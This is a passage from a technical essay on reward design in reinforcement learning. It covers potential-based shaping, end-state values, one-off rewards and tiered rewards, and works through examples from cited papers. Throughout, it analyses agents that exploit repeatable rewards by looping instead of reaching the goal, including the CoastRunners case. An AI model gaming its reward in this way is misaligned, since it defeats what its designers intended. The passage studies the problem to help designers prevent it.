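So potential-based shaping can't make a loop preferable that wasn't preferable before. For the same reason, it can't remove a loop that is already in the reward. In the ending task at $\gamma=0.99$, with a potential of 0 at the end, the potential of the start state has this effect:

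| Potential of the start | Loop, per round | Loop forever | Attempt at once | Loop's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 82.6 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 32.6 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −17.4 | 17.4 |

In the last row, the loop gives no reward, but the agent still chooses it. A designer who looked only at the reward per round would think the problem was solved.

The designer can keep the ranking intact without estimating any reward rate, but has to handle the end of an episode correctly. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the episode stops on arrival, the agent keeps the reward added by the potential, so the two states are worth $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$. The agent therefore chooses the state with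 zero reward for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit.

Shaping does change the order in which the agent tries things. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi$. A potential that rises towards the goal could therefore help agents like those of Çağatan and Zhao, which never tried completing laps. A bad potential is equivalent to bad initial values, which can make the search for the goal very long.

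In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) describe this problem on a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order. Their potentials were negative, so with discounting, an agent that stays at a potential of −10 receives $-10\gamma+10$ points per step, or 1 point at $\gamma=0.9$. This doesn't change the final ranking, but early in training it makes familiar states look better than untried ones. With all values starting at zero, the shaped agent learned far more slowly than one that lost a point per step.

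Potential-based shaping does seem robust to the scale of its rewards. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that on a humanoid robot it sped up learning only marginally, but tolerated badly scaled rewards much better than ordinary shaping did.

### A value for the end of the task

Grześ treats a potential left on an end state as an error, but Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same thing as a tool in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the designer wants total return but the algorithm can handle discounted return, and ask how much total return an agent loses by maximising discounted return instead.

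Their upper bound on the loss has three terms. Two shrink as training makes the learned values more accurate. The third is proportional to $L_{\max}(1-\gamma)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest possible episode, and it remains even when the learned values are perfect. Raising $\gamma$ reduces this term if episodes are short. If the agent can revisit states without limit, $L_{\max}$ is infinite, and so is the bound at every $\gamma$ below 1.

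An infinite bound allows failure but doesn't prove that it occurs, so Yin and colleagues add an example. An agent in state A can move to B and lose 1 point. From B it can end the task and lose another point, or return to A and gain $\gamma$ points. Each round trip loses $1-\gamma$ points, so going round forever has a total return of minus infinity, while leaving has a total return of −2. But the discounted return from A is −1 for going round and $-1-\gamma$ for leaving, so an agent that maximizes discounted return never leaves, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

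In this example, the reward for returning to A is $\gamma$, so changing the discount factor also changes the task. If we fix that reward at 0.95, leaving becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.983. The example shows that no single $\gamma$ is high enough for every task, but not that there is a task for which every $\gamma$ is too low. In a finite MDP with fixed rewards, a losing loop like this one always becomes the worse choice once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The practical difficulty is again that the designer doesn't know the required $\gamma$ in advance.

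Yin and colleagues suggest giving the end state a value $V$ other than the usual 0, instead of raising $\gamma$. In their example, $V=2/\gamma$ raises the return from leaving to $-1+\gamma$, which beats −1. Under discounting, an end value of $V$ has the same effect on the ranking as a charge of $(1-\gamma)V$ on every step before the end. In the running example at $\gamma=0.99$, the attempt overtakes the loop when $V$ exceeds about 21, which corresponds to the charge of 0.21 found above.

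Yin and colleagues, however, aim for the ranking by total return, which favors never reaching the end when rewards are positive. One of their tests was a random task with ten states, where ordinary steps gave 0.1 to 0.2 points and reaching the end gave 20, much the same choice as in the running example. They set the end value below −2,000, and two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, then learned to avoid the end for as long as the episode lasted. That is a success by total return, but if a designer had meant the 20 points to mark the goal, this change would have made the exploit more attractive.

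An end value on the wrong side of the limit can reverse the ranking. When every step gives the same reward $r$, the limit is $r/(1-\gamma)$. In CartPole, where the agent gets 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, this is 100 points at $\gamma=0.99$. A2C kept the pole up for the full 500 steps with an end value of 0, but ended the episode within ten steps with an end value of 100.1. In Acrobot, a swinging task where the agent loses 1 point per step, agents finished in under 100 steps with an end value of 0 and never finished with −100.1. The designer therefore has to know the discount factor and the reward per step, and choose an end value well away from the limit.

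Yin and colleagues' other repair changes the rewards in recorded episodes:

1. The program computes the total and discounted return of each episode.
2. It reassigns the discounted returns so that the episode with the highest total gets the highest discounted return, and so on down the list.
3. Among the better episodes, it widens the gaps so that each extra point of total return adds at least $k_{\min}$ points of discounted return.
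4. It adds the same amount to every reward in an episode, so that the discounted sum comes out at the new figure.

At $\gamma=0.97$, this improved performance significantly in all the experiments with simulated walkers and a lunar lander. On the lander, the agents performed about as well as those trained at 0.99. In episodes of up to 8,000 steps, it beat plain training at both 0.99 and 0.999 by the end.

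The designer must choose $k_{\min}$ to suit the size of the returns. For one algorithm on a walking robot, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average score from 3,470 to 3,041. The difference could be noise, since each setting had only five runs and the standard deviations were above 500. The bigger risk is again that total return may not be what the designer wants. In the running example with a 500-step limit, looping for the whole episode totals 500 points, while an immediate attempt at the goal totals 100. An agent with $\gamma=0.95$ prefers the attempt under the original rewards, but training it on recalibrated rewards would make it loop.

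### Rewards that the agent can collect only once

A loop needs a reward that the agent can collect again. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, compared one-off and repeatable rewards in a small Pac-Man game. Pac-Man won, for 10 points, by eating all the food, and lost 10 points if the ghost caught it. Each piece of food could be eaten once, but a reward for surviving came on every step. The table gives the share of games won, over 1,000 trials, by agents trained with Q-learning:

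| Reward per piece of food | Reward per step survived | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewards for food sped up learning but barely changed the final result. The survival reward nearly stopped the agent from winning. Zhai and colleagues explain that the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught it. A win was worth only as much as ten more steps of survival, so an agent able to keep dodging would earn more reward by delaying the win. But the win rate was still rising when training stopped, so slower learning may account for part of the difference.

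Zhai and colleagues call a rewarded state *one-way* if the agent can visit it at most once per episode. An agent can collect only finitely many such rewards, so eventually it gains nothing by delaying. Their main theorem for tasks with several routes gives conditions under which the agent will go from each one-way state to the nearest next one until the goal is within reach. It assumes that the task is deterministic, that all one-way states have equal rewards, and that these states are at least $h$ steps apart, with $\gamma+\gamma^h\le1$. (The theorem lists a second case for larger values, but the range of prizes it allows there is empty.) At $\gamma=0.9$ the states must be at least 22 steps apart, and at $\gamma=0.99$ at least 459. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments succeeded in a wider range of cases.

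With one-off rewards, the designer doesn't have to know any reward rates, but must be sure that the rewarded event can't recur. The targets in CoastRunners would have been one-off rewards if they had not reappeared. The state must also record what the agent has already collected.

If the designer is wrong about this, the size of the reward matters again. In another example from Zhai and colleagues, the goal gives 10 points and an intermediate state gives 100. The agent can re-enter the intermediate state by walking into a wall, so it stays there forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward collected at every step is worth ten times its size. Even if the goal were one step away, the agent would leave only if the intermediate reward were below 1 point.

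### Rewards in tiers

If the designer can't rule out repeatable rewards, the goal can still be made worth more than any amount of wandering. Zhou and colleagues sort states into tiers. With three tiers, these are obstacles, goals, and a background of everything else. Obstacles and goals end the task. The rewards must satisfy

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

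The middle term is the discounted return from staying in the background forever.

Putting the three rewards in the right order isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets with obstacle below background below goal, for a standard grid with a pool of lava. In 90.5% of them, the best policy under those rewards was *dominated*, meaning that some other policy was at every time at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit the lava, and did strictly better at some point. For example, with −1 for lava, −0.9 for the background and 0 for the goal, wandering forever at $\gamma=0.9$ is worth −9, so ending in the lava for −1 is better than wandering.

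Zhou and colleagues prove that under the tier condition, the best policy is never dominated. This rules out looping when the goal is certain, because reaching it then dominates looping, but not when the attempt can fail. An attempt with even odds has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and a 50% chance of hitting an obstacle, while looping has no chance of either. Neither dominates the other, so the guarantee permits either choice.

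Which one the agent prefers depends on $p$. The agent earns the background reward during the attempt as well, so the attempt's length drops out, and the attempt wins when

$$p\,r_{\text{goal}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{obstacle}} > \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of 0 for the obstacle, 1 per step of looping and 150 for the goal, looping forever is worth 100. The tiers are in order ($0<100<150$), but an attempt that succeeds half the time is worth 75, so the agent loops. It would attempt the goal only if its success rate were above two thirds. With rewards of −150, −1 and 0, a rate above one third is enough, and if the obstacle's reward is −101 instead, about 1% is enough. A designer who wants the agent to take the risk therefore still has to estimate its chance of success, just as with the step charge.

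The designer also has to know the tier of every state and the discount factor. Rewards of 0 for an obstacle, 1 for wandering and 20 for the goal satisfy the condition at $\gamma=0.9$, where wandering is worth 10. If someone later raises $\gamma$ to 0.99, wandering is worth 100 and the agent loops even when it is certain to reach the goal. With penalties of −15, −1 and 0 instead, the same change makes wandering worth −100, so the agent does better by hitting an obstacle than by searching for long.

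Zhou and colleagues extend the scheme to more tiers, for tasks with subgoals. All the rewards are zero or negative, so no loop outside the goal earns anything. Each tier's penalty must be more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the tier above, which is a factor of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Agents generally learned faster with tiered rewards than with a flat penalty of 1 point per step, and on several small grids adding more tiers sped up learning further.

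Neural networks work poorly with such a wide range of numbers. Zhou and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.5 to limit the spread, but when they compressed the rewards to between −1 and 0, the upper tiers still became almost indistinguishable. In a task with four connected rooms, performance fell steadily as they increased the number of tiers beyond five.
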